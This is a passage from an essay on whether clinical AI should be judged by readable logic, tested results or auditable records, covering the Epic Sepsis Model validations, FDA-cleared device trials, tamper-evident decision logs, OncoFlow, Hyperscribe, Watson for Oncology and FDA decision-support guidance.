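The philosopher Alex John London made this argument in 2019, beginning with a comparison to engineering. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will hold, because engineers know the relevant forces and materials almost completely. Medical knowledge is much less complete. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain.

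Plausible theories have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes as much breast tissue as possible, because they believed it would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Another theory led oncologists to treat advanced breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, which also harmed patients. When researchers gave beta-carotene to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them, those people developed more lung cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group. The reasoning behind these treatments was easy to follow, but it took trials to show that it was wrong.

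London adds that doctors' own judgement is partly opaque. When a patient differs from the people in a trial, the doctor adjusts the treatment using associations learned from experience. Other people cannot inspect these associations, and the doctor may not be able to state them. An algorithm is at least easy to test on thousands of cases. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", since a less accurate model misses some patients' diseases and leads to needless procedures for others.

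London also reads the asthma case differently from Caruana and colleagues. The pneumonia model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and the mistake would have been to use it for a different decision. London would therefore approve a system only for the exact decision it has been tested on. Reading the model might even encourage misuse, because people tend to treat a plausible association as a cause.

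The historical examples are strong evidence that a good theory cannot replace a trial, but they bear less directly on whether an auditor should read a program. Lithium's unknown mechanism is a gap in our knowledge of the brain, whereas operational logic concerns what the software does. An auditor who finds the asthma term learns how the program will score the next patient with asthma, without needing a theory of pneumonia. London doubts that reading the program improves reliability enough to justify a loss of accuracy, but that loss is often small on tables of patient data.

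Critics of London reply that a less accurate system could still do patients more good if doctors understood it better and so used it better. That may be true of some systems, but finding out means comparing how patients fare when doctors use each one, so the objection still supports judging systems by tested results.

### False reassurance about single decisions

In 2021 the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued that current explanation methods give clinicians false reassurance about individual patients. Suppose a detector reports a broken hip and its heat map highlights the neck of the thigh bone. The doctor sees a faint line there and assumes that the network used it too. But the map would look the same if the network had responded to the bone's texture or a deformed joint in the same place. The doctor has supplied a reason for the detector's result, and could do so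 just as easily if the result were wrong.

Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a similar argument by Babic and colleagues, who say that post-hoc explanations give people "ersatz understanding". People believe they understand the model better, although they have learned little from the explanation about how it works.

In a 2020 talk, summarised in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people who could see a model's weights were less likely to catch its obvious errors than people who could not. Ghassemi would instead tell doctors when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because its training data included few patients like the one in front of them. Ghassemi does support using explanations in audits. Unlike a doctor with one patient and one heat map, an auditor who looks at hundreds of maps may notice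 that many of them highlight chest drains, and can then use labelled cases to test whether the model relies on the drains.

Gerdes (2024), in *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making*, calls judging systems by tested results the validation view and objects that it leaves out the conversation between doctor and patient. In an example Gerdes takes from Bjerring and Busch, an accurate but opaque system recommends a double mastectomy. Without some account of the reasons, the doctor cannot discuss the recommendation properly and the patient cannot give informed consent. Gerdes would therefore require both thorough validation and a post-hoc explanation.

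This objection is serious when a recommendation depends on what the patient values. However, the proposed remedy has the same problem that Ghassemi and colleagues identified. If the explanation is unfaithful, the patient consents for reasons that did not produce the recommendation. The doctor can still discuss the patient's risk, the evidence for surgery and the alternatives without access to the model's weights.

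### What the tests have to measure

A model that predicts risk needs both good discrimination and good calibration. Discrimination, which the AUC measures, is the model's ability to give higher scores to patients who will have the outcome than to patients who won't. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs.

Suppose a model gives five patients the following risks of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail:

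| Patient | Predicted risk | Developed sepsis? | Every risk halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Yes | 40% |
| B | 60% | No | 30% |
| C | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| D | 20% | No | 10% |
| E | 10% | No | 5% |

There are six ways to pair a patient who developed sepsis with one who did not. The model ranks the pair correctly in five of them and fails only when it puts B above C, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. The predicted risks add up to 2.1 expected cases, and two patients developed sepsis, so the model is about right on average. (A real check needs hundreds of patients, and it compares predictions with outcomes separately at low, medium and high risk.)

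Halving every risk leaves the order unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.83. But the predicted risks now add up to only 1.05 cases, about half the true number. A hospital that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 35% would have treated A and C under the original model but would now miss C. A test report that gives only the AUC would not show this fault.

Advocates of testing don't consider one good score enough. London proposes that regulators approve AI systems for specific tasks, much as they approve drugs for specific conditions. Before approval, developers would validate the systems externally at several sites and look for the conditions under which accuracy breaks down. They would also report results for subgroups.

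Researchers would next run a prospective study, which follows new patients instead of analysing old records. The most informative kind is a randomised trial that compares care using the system with usual care. Gerdes cites one such trial by Lång and colleagues, in which AI support cut the work of reading breast-screening scans by 44.3% and the researchers judged the procedure safe. After release, hospitals would keep measuring the system's performance, because patients and clinical practice change.

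### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model shows what outside testing can reveal about a system whose logic is proprietary. Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software to more than half of American hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model regularly recalculates a score for each patient, and the hospital's software alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

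Researchers at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model in 2021. They checked the model's scores against actual sepsis cases in 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Their definition of sepsis was close to the one federal agencies use. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%. The AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and calibration was also poor.

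At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). About one flagged patient in eight had sepsis, and many of those patients were already receiving treatment. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the patients it could have helped most.

This test showed that the model performed badly at Michigan, but not why. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the researchers' explanation, which relied on knowing how Epic had developed the model. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had already recognised. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers,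 said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was imprecise and of little clinical use. A hospital that compared the two AUCs without knowing the definitions could easily have missed the reason for the difference.

A second Michigan test narrowed down the cause without examining the model's internal workings. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes how researchers compared the model's performance on 77,000 adult inpatients when they counted its scores up to different points in the hospital stay. With scores from the whole stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, with only those from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a standard test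 for infection in the blood.

The researchers suspect that the model was picking up signs that doctors were already worried about sepsis, such as orders for tests and antibiotics. The pattern fits that explanation well but does not show which inputs were responsible. Anyone with the list of weights could have checked, because the first version of the model was a form of logistic regression, which a person can read. Secrecy was therefore a bigger obstacle than complexity. With a published table of weights, a reader might have spotted the problem with antibiotic orders within minutes, but a hospital could not have learned from the table that the model would miss two-thirds of its sepsis cases.

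A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals found that the model's performance also varied by hospital, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A model with a poor AUC can still help some patients. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reported that emergency patients flagged by Epic's model received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the warnings. This is the hospital's own account of a trial in one emergency department, so it does not refute the Michigan findings, but it does show that accuracy and benefit to patients need separate tests.

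### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, which are harder to read than the original regression, and hospitals can tune it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across sites, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis. On this evidence, replacing the more readable model with a less readable one was an improvement, which supports London's position.

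False alarms remain a problem. When each hospital set its threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had the condition. The score needed to do so was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied the other's threshold could get very different results. The test also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against relying on their scores. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

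How researchers count the scores also matters. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) applied two methods to the same 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, using the new version without local tuning. The common method takes only the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, from the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and about six false alerts for every true one.

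That method ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later developed sepsis. Most other patients also had short stays, which left little time for a false alarm and so raised the score. When the researchers instead checked each hour's prediction against whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. These hourly results are closer to what a nurse experiences on the ward.

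Tuttle and colleagues also show why subgroup results matter. Among patients without sepsis, the model left 99% of those under 34 unflagged but only 68% of those over 69, an age group in which sepsis is far more common. A hospital with mostly elderly patients would be unwise to rely on the overall figure of 88%.

### Three devices in 1,357

The Epic model has had more outside scrutiny than most clinical AI. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They linked 34 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Twelve had posted results. Only three had a trial whose main outcome was patient-centred, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured diagnostic accuracy or another indirect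 outcome. Nine of the 34 trials reported any subgroup analysis, and three reported results by race or ethnicity.

These counts are approximate, because the researchers found registered trials through links in the FDA's public summaries and may have missed some. They also class four of the 34 "prospective" trials as retrospective. Some devices may not need a trial that measures survival. For example, if a program finds broken hips as reliably as a radiologist does, doctors already know that treating them helps. But the shortage is too large for these caveats to explain. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found that six had randomised trials and 31 had demographic information about the people in the tests.

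Abulibdeh and colleagues attribute the shortage largely to incentives. Most AI devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, which may itself have had little clinical testing. Investors reward quick clearance, while a long trial costs money and might produce a bad result. Insurers may pay for a cleared device even if no one has shown that it helps patients.

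Testing can be the right standard for licensing clinical AI even if few developers meet it. But the shortage weakens a common use of that standard, because a vendor cannot cite tested results to dismiss a request for readable logic if nobody has done the tests. Anyone who defends opaque systems on London's grounds should also oppose the use of many devices now on sale, at least until someone has tested them. Readable logic alone would not make up for the missing tests, because a model that everyone can follow may still not help patients.

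### Tests of past patients

Every test covers patients whom doctors have already treated, under the standards of care at the time. Suppose the vendor of the diabetes system tested it in 2025 and found that it agreed with NICE's guideline in 95% of cases. In February 2026 NICE changed the first treatment for most patients. The reported figure would still be 95%, although many of the answers counted as correct were now out of date. An auditor who could read a rule that recommended metformin alone would see the problem the same day.

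Defenders of testing answer that tests can be repeated, which is a good point in this case. The vendor could update the expected answers and rerun the same cases within hours, which would catch outdated advice even in a model that nobody can understand. Predictions about patients take longer to recheck because the hospital has to wait for enough outcomes. Ghassemi raised this worry about pandemics, when a model may give wrong predictions before anyone has time to update it.

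Repeating a test is also less informative when the system's advice changes patients' care. A hospital can safely measure a model's accuracy under current practice by running it silently, calculating scores without showing them to staff, as the Boston hospitals did. But the pneumonia model would have passed a silent test as easily as an ordinary accuracy test, because the danger would have appeared only when doctors acted on the scores. A randomised trial could detect that danger, but it would put participants at some risk, so reading the model first has a clear advantage here.

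Live alerts also complicate testing. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders and so help create a case that is then counted as a correct prediction. A large effect of this kind is unlikely, because sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived.

Repeated testing protects patients only if hospitals act on the results. In August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, 731 hospitals were using the new version of Epic's model, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

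## The case for records of sources, versions and steps

Suppose a patient dies of sepsis at a hospital that uses Epic's model, and no alert appeared. An investigator first has to find out which version was running, what data it had received by then, and whether anybody saw its score. Neither a table of weights nor a validation study contains those facts. Some researchers therefore think auditors need a reliable record of what happened more than an account of a system's inner workings.

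Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on legal liability for language models' errors, distinguishes traceability from explainability. Traceability concerns what happened, which for Xu includes what the clinician did with the output. Explainability concerns what inside the model caused the output. Xu argues that only traceability can be the main basis for legal accountability. Explanation methods have known weaknesses on models with billions of parameters, require too many resources to run on every output in a busy clinic, and give results that few clinicians or lawyers can interpret.

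The argument is strong for debugging. An investigator can check dates and values to find an old kidney result or an outdated guideline, two of the possible causes in the diabetes example, even if nobody understands the model. Records also help a hospital find other patients with the same problem. After NICE replaced its diabetes guideline in February 2026, a hospital with good records could have searched for every new recommendation that still relied on the old version. Neither a readable model nor a good test result supplies that list of patients. The same kind of record works for a hand-written rule, a risk equation or a language model whose weights the vendor keeps secret.

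Xu treats traceability as a complement to explanation, which developers still need to make systems safer. The article's proposals are untested.

### What a record should contain

Xu's minimum record includes the input, output and model version, which Mui and colleagues also ask for. It adds the version of the document collection, the sources retrieved, a time stamp, an estimate of the model's uncertainty, and the clinician's response, including how long the review took. *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support* (Alu and Oluwadare, 2026) proposes also recording the guideline section and the sentences behind each claim. Their design, which they have not built, would log every update to the document collection too, so an auditor could see what guidance the system had on a given day.

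The fictional entry below adapts one of Xu's scenarios. Apixaban prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but too much can cause serious bleeding. The usual dose is 5 mg twice daily. Under the prescribing information, patients take half that dose if they meet at least two of three criteria: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a creatinine level (a blood measure of kidney function) of 1.5 mg/dL or more.

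| Field | Fictional entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Patient inputs | Age 82; weight 58 kg, measured 2 November 2026; creatinine 1.1 mg/dL, measured 3 November 2026 | Whether the values match the chart and are recent |
| Model and software version | Dosing assistant 4.2, language model release of 15 September 2026, prompt 17 | Whether the hospital had approved this combination |
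| Guideline title and date | Hospital Anticoagulation Guideline, version 6, 12 January 2026 | Whether version 6 was current on the day |
| Passage retrieved | Section 4, which lists the three criteria and the reduced dose | Whether the passage exists and covers this patient |
| Intermediate step | "One criterion met (age). No reduction." | Whether this follows from the inputs and the passage |
| Output | Apixaban 5 mg twice daily | Whether it matches the step above |
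| Clinician's action | Approved unchanged after 9 seconds, 3 November 2026 | Who approved the dose, and whether anyone altered it |

The patient meets the age and weight criteria, so the dose is twice what it should be. The inputs were right, the guideline was current and the retrieved passage was correct, so the model made the error when it applied the passage to the patient. A recorded weight of 85 kg would instead have suggested that someone had swapped two digits and the model had applied the guideline correctly to a wrong input. If the output had quoted a guideline but the retrieval field had been empty, the model would probably have invented the quotation, as it does in Xu's original scenario.

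The hospital can act on this entry without knowing why the model overlooked the weight. It can add a fixed rule that counts the criteria, then search the log for other patients whose dose breaks the rule.

The entry doesn't show why the model arrived at 5 mg. The intermediate step is text that the model generated, and Xu points out that a model's account of its own reasoning is just another output. The model may have reached the dose in some other way. Running the case again may not settle the question, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The nine-second review time suggests haste, but the entry doesn't show what the doctor read. It also doesn't show whether the guideline gives good advice.

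### Tamper-evident logs

After a patient comes to harm, somebody may want to alter the record. Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026), in *ClinGuard*, describe a log that exposes such changes. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, a change of one character gives a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly construct another text that gives the same one. The code for each entry also covers the code before it:

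hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If the apixaban order is entry 500 and someone later changes "5 mg" to "2.5 mg", the code computed from entry 500 will no longer match the copy stored in entry 501. To hide the change, the forger would have to recompute entry 501 and every entry after it.

An administrator with full control of the log could rewrite it or delete the most recent entries. Wu and colleagues therefore require the hospital to send the latest code to an outside party at regular intervals, keep the log on storage that cannot be overwritten, and give an oversight body a read-only copy. If the outside party already holds the code for entry 600, a rewritten log will not match it.

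Alu and Oluwadare would store the codes in a ledger that several authorised institutions share. Wu and colleagues consider that unnecessary inside a single hospital, though it may help when a hospital and an insurer have no administrator in common. Either design protects only what went into the log, so if the software recorded the wrong weight, the log will preserve that error.

### Automated compliance checks

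Once records have a fixed format, software can check them. In *Audit-as-code*, Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan (2026) turn written governance requirements into small programs that run whenever a developer changes an AI system. The programs examine evidence such as dataset versions, test results and decision logs, and return "pass", "warn" or "block", with instructions for fixing any fault.

The method scores traceability and explainability separately, from 0 to 1. A system has to reach the minimum for its risk level on both, so excellent records cannot make up for poor explanations. Some faults, such as a leak of personal information, block the release regardless of the scores. The requirements have version numbers, so an auditor can see when somebody lowered a threshold. Muhammad and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. A "pass" is only as meaningful as the checks, and somebody still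 has to decide how to test for something like "appropriate oversight".

ClinGuard supervises a language model that does administrative work, such as finding a patient a place in a nursing facility. Before each action goes ahead, fixed rules check the model's permissions, the evidence for each claim, the relevant policy, the completeness of the documents and the name of the person responsible. The software then approves the action, returns it for revision, or blocks it and alerts a member of staff. A similar rule could have compared the apixaban dose with the recorded age, weight and creatinine and stopped the order. Another could reject any recommendation based on an outdated version of a guideline. Rules like these are readable logic of the kind MYCIN used, so the case for records partly depends on the case for readable systems.

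Wu and colleagues tested the rules by inserting faults into proposed actions, such as an invented policy number or out-of-date patient information. The rules caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in proposals based on synthetic patients, and 87.4% of 500 in proposals based on real hospital records. These figures probably overstate the system's performance, because the researchers derived the faults from the rules. No action in the tests reached approval, partly because the data lacked required forms, so the results don't show how often the rules would block sound actions.

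### OncoFlow

OncoFlow prepares cases for meetings where cancer specialists agree on a patient's treatment. It was one of four products to complete the pilot of the AI Airlock, a programme in which Britain's medical device regulator, the MHRA, works with manufacturers on unresolved regulatory problems. One of OncoFlow's models extracts facts from medical reports, such as tumour size, and another matches those facts to treatment guidelines. An auditor can therefore compare the extracted facts with the reports before considering the recommendation.

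MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) describes tests of methods for extracting information from breast cancer reports, using 9,000 reports on tissue samples and 3,000 on scans from Barts Health, a group of NHS hospitals in London. Hand-written text-matching rules extracted dates and numbers well but failed on more complex findings, which doctors describe in many different ways. Language models were less readable than these rules but much more accurate on this task, reaching up to 90% accuracy after the developers added clinical rules to their prompts.

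The matching model retrieves text from NICE and European Society for Medical Oncology guidelines and from an English cancer centre's drug protocols, and quotes the relevant sections in its suggestions. The best version found the relevant guidelines with 92% accuracy and the drug protocols with 100%. It did worse where guidelines overlapped or lacked clear criteria for a subgroup of patients. The hallucination rate was 3.4%, and the system tended to overgeneralise where the guidelines had gaps.

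If the 90% and 92% figures applied to whole cases and the two stages' errors were independent, both stages would succeed in about 83% of cases (0.90 × 0.92). By this rough estimate, at least one stage would fail in the other 17%, and an auditor would want to know which.

Most of the 16 clinicians who answered a survey wanted this kind of detail. Twelve rated understanding the AI's reasoning as extremely important. Seven preferred a full breakdown of the data and logic, six preferred step-by-step reasoning, and three were satisfied with a brief summary. A survey this small is weak evidence even about preferences, and it did not test whether the detail helped anyone catch an error.

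MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* describes a March 2025 meeting where experts discussed OncoFlow. They agreed that the displayed reasoning should show which data sources were missing, and some wanted alerts when a guideline changed. A plain log of retrieved passages would satisfy neither request, because it lists only what the system found.

### Hyperscribe

Hyperscribe, made by the American company Canvas Medical, turns the conversation between a clinician and a patient into updates to the patient's record. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, describe its four stages:

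1. A speech-to-text model converts the audio into a transcript that identifies each speaker.
2. A language model converts the transcript into instructions, such as adding a diagnosis.
3. The software fills in the details of each instruction, including standard codes for diseases and drugs.
4. The software combines these details with the patient's chart and produces a command that changes the record.

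The full chart enters only at stage 4, which keeps the earlier stages from mixing old information with what people said that day. The log can store each stage's prompts, responses, timing and model settings.

One clinician complained that the software had attributed a father's psychiatric problems to his daughter, the patient. The team traced the error to stage 2, where the prompt gave only vague directions about who was speaking. They rewrote that prompt without having to rework the later stages. They also changed their speech-to-text provider. Complaints of this kind fell to two, but how much each change contributed is unknown.

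Canvas Medical compares each new version with earlier ones before release. Twenty clinicians wrote 1,646 scoring guides for 823 cases, 736 of them from real consultations. A language model then used the guides to score ten notes per case from each of seven versions. In the table, the lower quartile is the score that three-quarters of the notes matched or exceeded.

| Version | Main change | Median score | Lower quartile |
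|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Starting point | 84.0% | 54.2% |
| 2 | New prompts and safeguards | 83.9% | 50.7% |
| 3 | Stricter data format | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| 4 | Detection of instructions by section of the note | 83.3% | 58.5% |
| 5 | Newer language models | 94.7% | 81.0% |
| 6 | Smaller models for simple stages | 94.8% | 81.0% |
| 7 | Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 80.0% |

Three rounds of engineering left the median almost unchanged. Switching to newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic then raised it by about 11 points. Shah and colleagues also conclude that better models mattered more than changes to prompts or formats. The team used the logs to repair particular faults, but most of the measured improvement came from replacing one opaque model with another.

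User feedback looks more favourable to the engineering work. Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September 2025 to 30.0% in December. However, the study collected only 107 comments over the whole period, all from early adopters, and did not compare the results with those of a team that lacked such logs. Canvas Medical funded the study, and its staff and contractors led it.

Some faults remained unexplained even with these logs. Mixing data between patients is among the most dangerous faults a record system can have. Shah and colleagues give it as an example of a problem that needs longer research, with the note "root cause unclear".

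### Watson for Oncology

A record can be complete while the reasoning behind a recommendation is wrong. A common example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and displayed supporting studies. According to Hackstadt, Watson recommended a drug to a patient whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, and cited a study showing that the drug worked. The drug was meant for cancer that had spread there.

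The account comes from Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon at Pusan National University Hospital in South Korea. He described the problem in 2017 to the medical news site STAT, whose investigation Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. Kang said that Watson sometimes recommended taxanes, a type of chemotherapy, for patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, although doctors normally used them only when it had. The study Watson displayed covered patients whose cancer *had* spread to the nodes. Hackstadt leaves out this detail, which would have let a careful reader notice the mismatch. Kang's account is also one doctor's description of a recurring problem, and it gives no particular case that others could check.

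A log of such a case could accurately record the patient's details, the recommended drug and a genuine study, yet omit the real basis for the advice. According to STAT, Watson's recommendations came entirely from training by doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and the software looked up supporting literature separately. The study was therefore an unfaithful post-hoc explanation, and Kang could not find out why Watson had recommended the drug.

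A better record would have led back to the training cases, the New York doctors who preferred a taxane for them, and their reasons. So the story is as much a reason to record the right things as a warning about records. Even with that record, a person would still have had to judge whether the doctors' reasons were sound.

Alu and Oluwadare try to prevent a repeat by restricting the model to sources it has already retrieved. Language models sometimes cite real documents that do not support their claims, so a second AI component would also compare each recommendation with the cited text before a clinician sees it. This check might well have caught the mistaken use of the taxane study, since the mismatch was visible from which patients the study covered.

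A second STAT report, from 2018, is easy to confuse with Kang's account. According to Fortune (2018), the STAT report drew on internal documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" and attributed them to training on hypothetical patients. Fortune also reports that no patients were harmed and that IBM disputed the STAT report as inaccurate and out of date.

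### Storage, privacy and staff time

Xu would keep log entries for as long as medical records, 7 to 30 years depending on the country. Hospitals would keep children's entries at least until the child reaches adulthood and the time limit for bringing a lawsuit has then passed. Xu concedes that this would be expensive, especially for poorer health systems. Making the log tamper-evident takes little computing time. On Wu and colleagues' test system, adding an entry took about 0.03 milliseconds and verifying 100,000 entries took 656 milliseconds. Most of the expense would come from storing the prompts, documents and outputs, and from connecting the log to a hospital's other software.

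The log is also another copy of sensitive information. Xu proposes sending the model only the patient data it needs, replacing names with codes, and recording the type of data instead of the value where possible. Recording only the type can defeat the purpose of the log, because the apixaban investigator has to see that the weight was 58 kg, not just that the software read a weight. Alu and Oluwadare keep the clinical data in the hospital's secure storage and put only hashes in the shared ledger. This works as long as the hospital keeps the originals. But if the hospital hashed a single weight without mixing in a secret value, an intruder could discover the weight by hashing every plausible one until a hash matched.

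Staff time may be the hardest expense to reduce. Wu and colleagues warn that every automated rule needs an owner and a review date, or the software may keep enforcing superseded guidance. ClinGuard does not authorise any action when it cannot write to its log, so a fault in the log could halt work that needs its authorisation. At Canvas Medical, building the tests and running them on seven versions took 919 hours of clinicians' time and $25,334 of computing. More of this went to evaluation than to record-keeping, and the team can reuse the scoring guides, so the remaining expense for each further version is about $3,600 of computing.

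Xu replies that banks and the people who run drug trials already keep comparable records, so this record-keeping is feasible if hospitals introduce it in stages. Some developers will have to pay for part of it anyway, because the EU's AI Act requires automatic logging in high-risk systems.

Commercial secrecy is another obstacle. A hospital can record all inputs to a vendor's model and all its outputs, but it depends on the vendor to identify the version that produced each output. Xu calls logging without the vendor's full cooperation "second-best". To encourage cooperation, Xu proposes giving developers some protection in lawsuits if they support these logs and meet seven other standards, including independent testing and public reporting of error rates.

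## What regulators ask developers and hospitals to explain

A hospital usually depends on the vendor for version numbers, test results and any explanation of a system's logic. Laws can compel the vendor to supply these, and official guidance can encourage it to. The main rules in the United States, the European Union and Britain mostly call for test results, records and a general description of how the system works, and they don't require interpretable models.

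### Explanation as the price of exemption

American law treats software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device, which puts it under the FDA. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act exempted some clinical decision support. To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
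2. It works from medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional and leaves the decision to that person. Software that advises patients directly remains a device.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion is a condition of exemption, so a developer can choose not to explain its software. The software then remains a device, and the developer may need clearance or approval before selling it. If the software meets all four criteria, it is exempt from device regulation, and the FDA doesn't have to check the explanation before the software goes on sale. The government can bring a type of software back under regulation if it is reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health, but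 only after giving notice and inviting comments.

Software with readable logic can still fail to qualify for the exemption. The rules that Bouzinier and colleagues wrote for sorting genetic variants are easy to follow, but the FDA counts genetic sequences as patterns, so software that analyses them fails the first criterion. The hip fracture detector also fails this criterion, however well it is explained, because it analyses X-rays.

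### The fourth criterion, clause by clause

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, sets out how the agency interprets the four criteria. It replaced a version published about three weeks earlier. The guidance, unlike the law, is not binding, so developers may use another approach if it also lets a professional review the basis for a recommendation.

Under the guidance, the fictional apixaban dosing assistant could count as directing treatment because it recommends a single dose. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Whether the FDA would enforce the rules for this assistant would then depend on the fourth criterion.

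| What the guidance recommends | What the dosing assistant might show | What this gives an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use, users and patients | "For doctors prescribing apixaban to adults with atrial fibrillation. Not for emergencies." | Limits of use |
| Inputs, how to obtain them and the quality needed | Age, recent weight and recent creatinine, taken from the chart | Records |
| Summary of the method | "A language model finds the dose criteria in the hospital's guideline and applies them to the patient." | General logic |
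| Data behind the method | Ages, sexes and kidney function of the patients in the development and test data | Origin of the data |
| Validation results | Share of correct doses, overall and among patients with poor kidney function | Test results |
| Sources, with date or version | Hospital Anticoagulation Guideline, version 6, 12 January 2026 | Records |
| How the logic applied to this patient | Age 82, met. Weight 58 kg, met. Creatinine 1.1 mg/dL, not met. Two of three, so halve the dose. | Readable logic for one case |
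| Missing or unexpected data | A warning if the chart has no recent weight | Records |

Under the guidance, developers should give this account in plain language, however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. A vendor therefore can't rely on trade secrecy to withhold the whole basis of a recommendation. But the developer need only summarise the general approach, such as expert opinion, statistical modelling or machine learning, and the summary "could include, for example, the logic or methods relied upon". The clause doesn't require developers to disclose the model's weights. A doctor would have little use for them, though an auditor looking for the cause of a fault might want more than a summary.

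The clauses on data and validation are more demanding. The description of the data should let a professional judge whether the data represent the local patients and whether the developer kept the development and test data separate. The account of the results should identify patient groups in which performance is untested or highly variable. This is close to what advocates of testing want, but the criterion sets no minimum accuracy, so a tool with mediocre results could satisfy this clause by reporting them honestly.

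Guidelines should appear with their date or version, and the professional should be able to consult them. In a footnote about prescription drugs, the FDA adds that developers should keep the information up to date, display its source prominently and give users a way to reach the current version. Users need that access because a date alone doesn't show whether a newer guideline exists. A doctor who saw "NICE, 2022" beside a recommendation for metformin alone might not know that NICE changed its advice in February 2026. The FDA guidance sets no deadline for updating the software after such a change.

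The clause on how the logic applied to the patient comes closest to the readable systems of the 1970s. One of the FDA's examples, software that lists treatment options for patients with kidney failure, shows how the patient's details match the criteria in the practice guidelines and flags expected information that is missing from the record. In the apixaban case, a similar display would have shown "One criterion met (age)" beside a weight of 58 kg, and a doctor who read both might well have noticed the mistake.

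A language model's displayed steps may not reflect how it reached its output, but the guidance does not ask developers to show that they do. It says only that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion.

Longer explanations take longer to read. The FDA recommends first showing the information that matters most for the decision and making the rest available on request.

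### Where the FDA draws the line

The guidance describes two very similar programs and classifies one as exempt and the other as a device. Each uses the patient's diagnosis and demographic details to rank approved drugs by the results reported in a database of clinical studies.

The exempt program ranks chemotherapy drugs. It gives the doctor the full study reports, a short summary of each study's strength, and an account of how the developer selected the studies. It also explains the ranking, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows the warnings from each drug's current label.

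The other program ranks treatments for depression. It clearly identifies its users, patients and inputs, but it does not provide the full study reports, identify which studies best match the patient, or show the warnings. It therefore fails the fourth criterion and remains a device.

The two programs could use the same ranking method and be equally accurate, so the FDA regulates them differently only because their developers disclose different information. This makes sense if doctors use that information. Otherwise, the chemotherapy program has escaped FDA oversight because its developer supplied documents that nobody reads.

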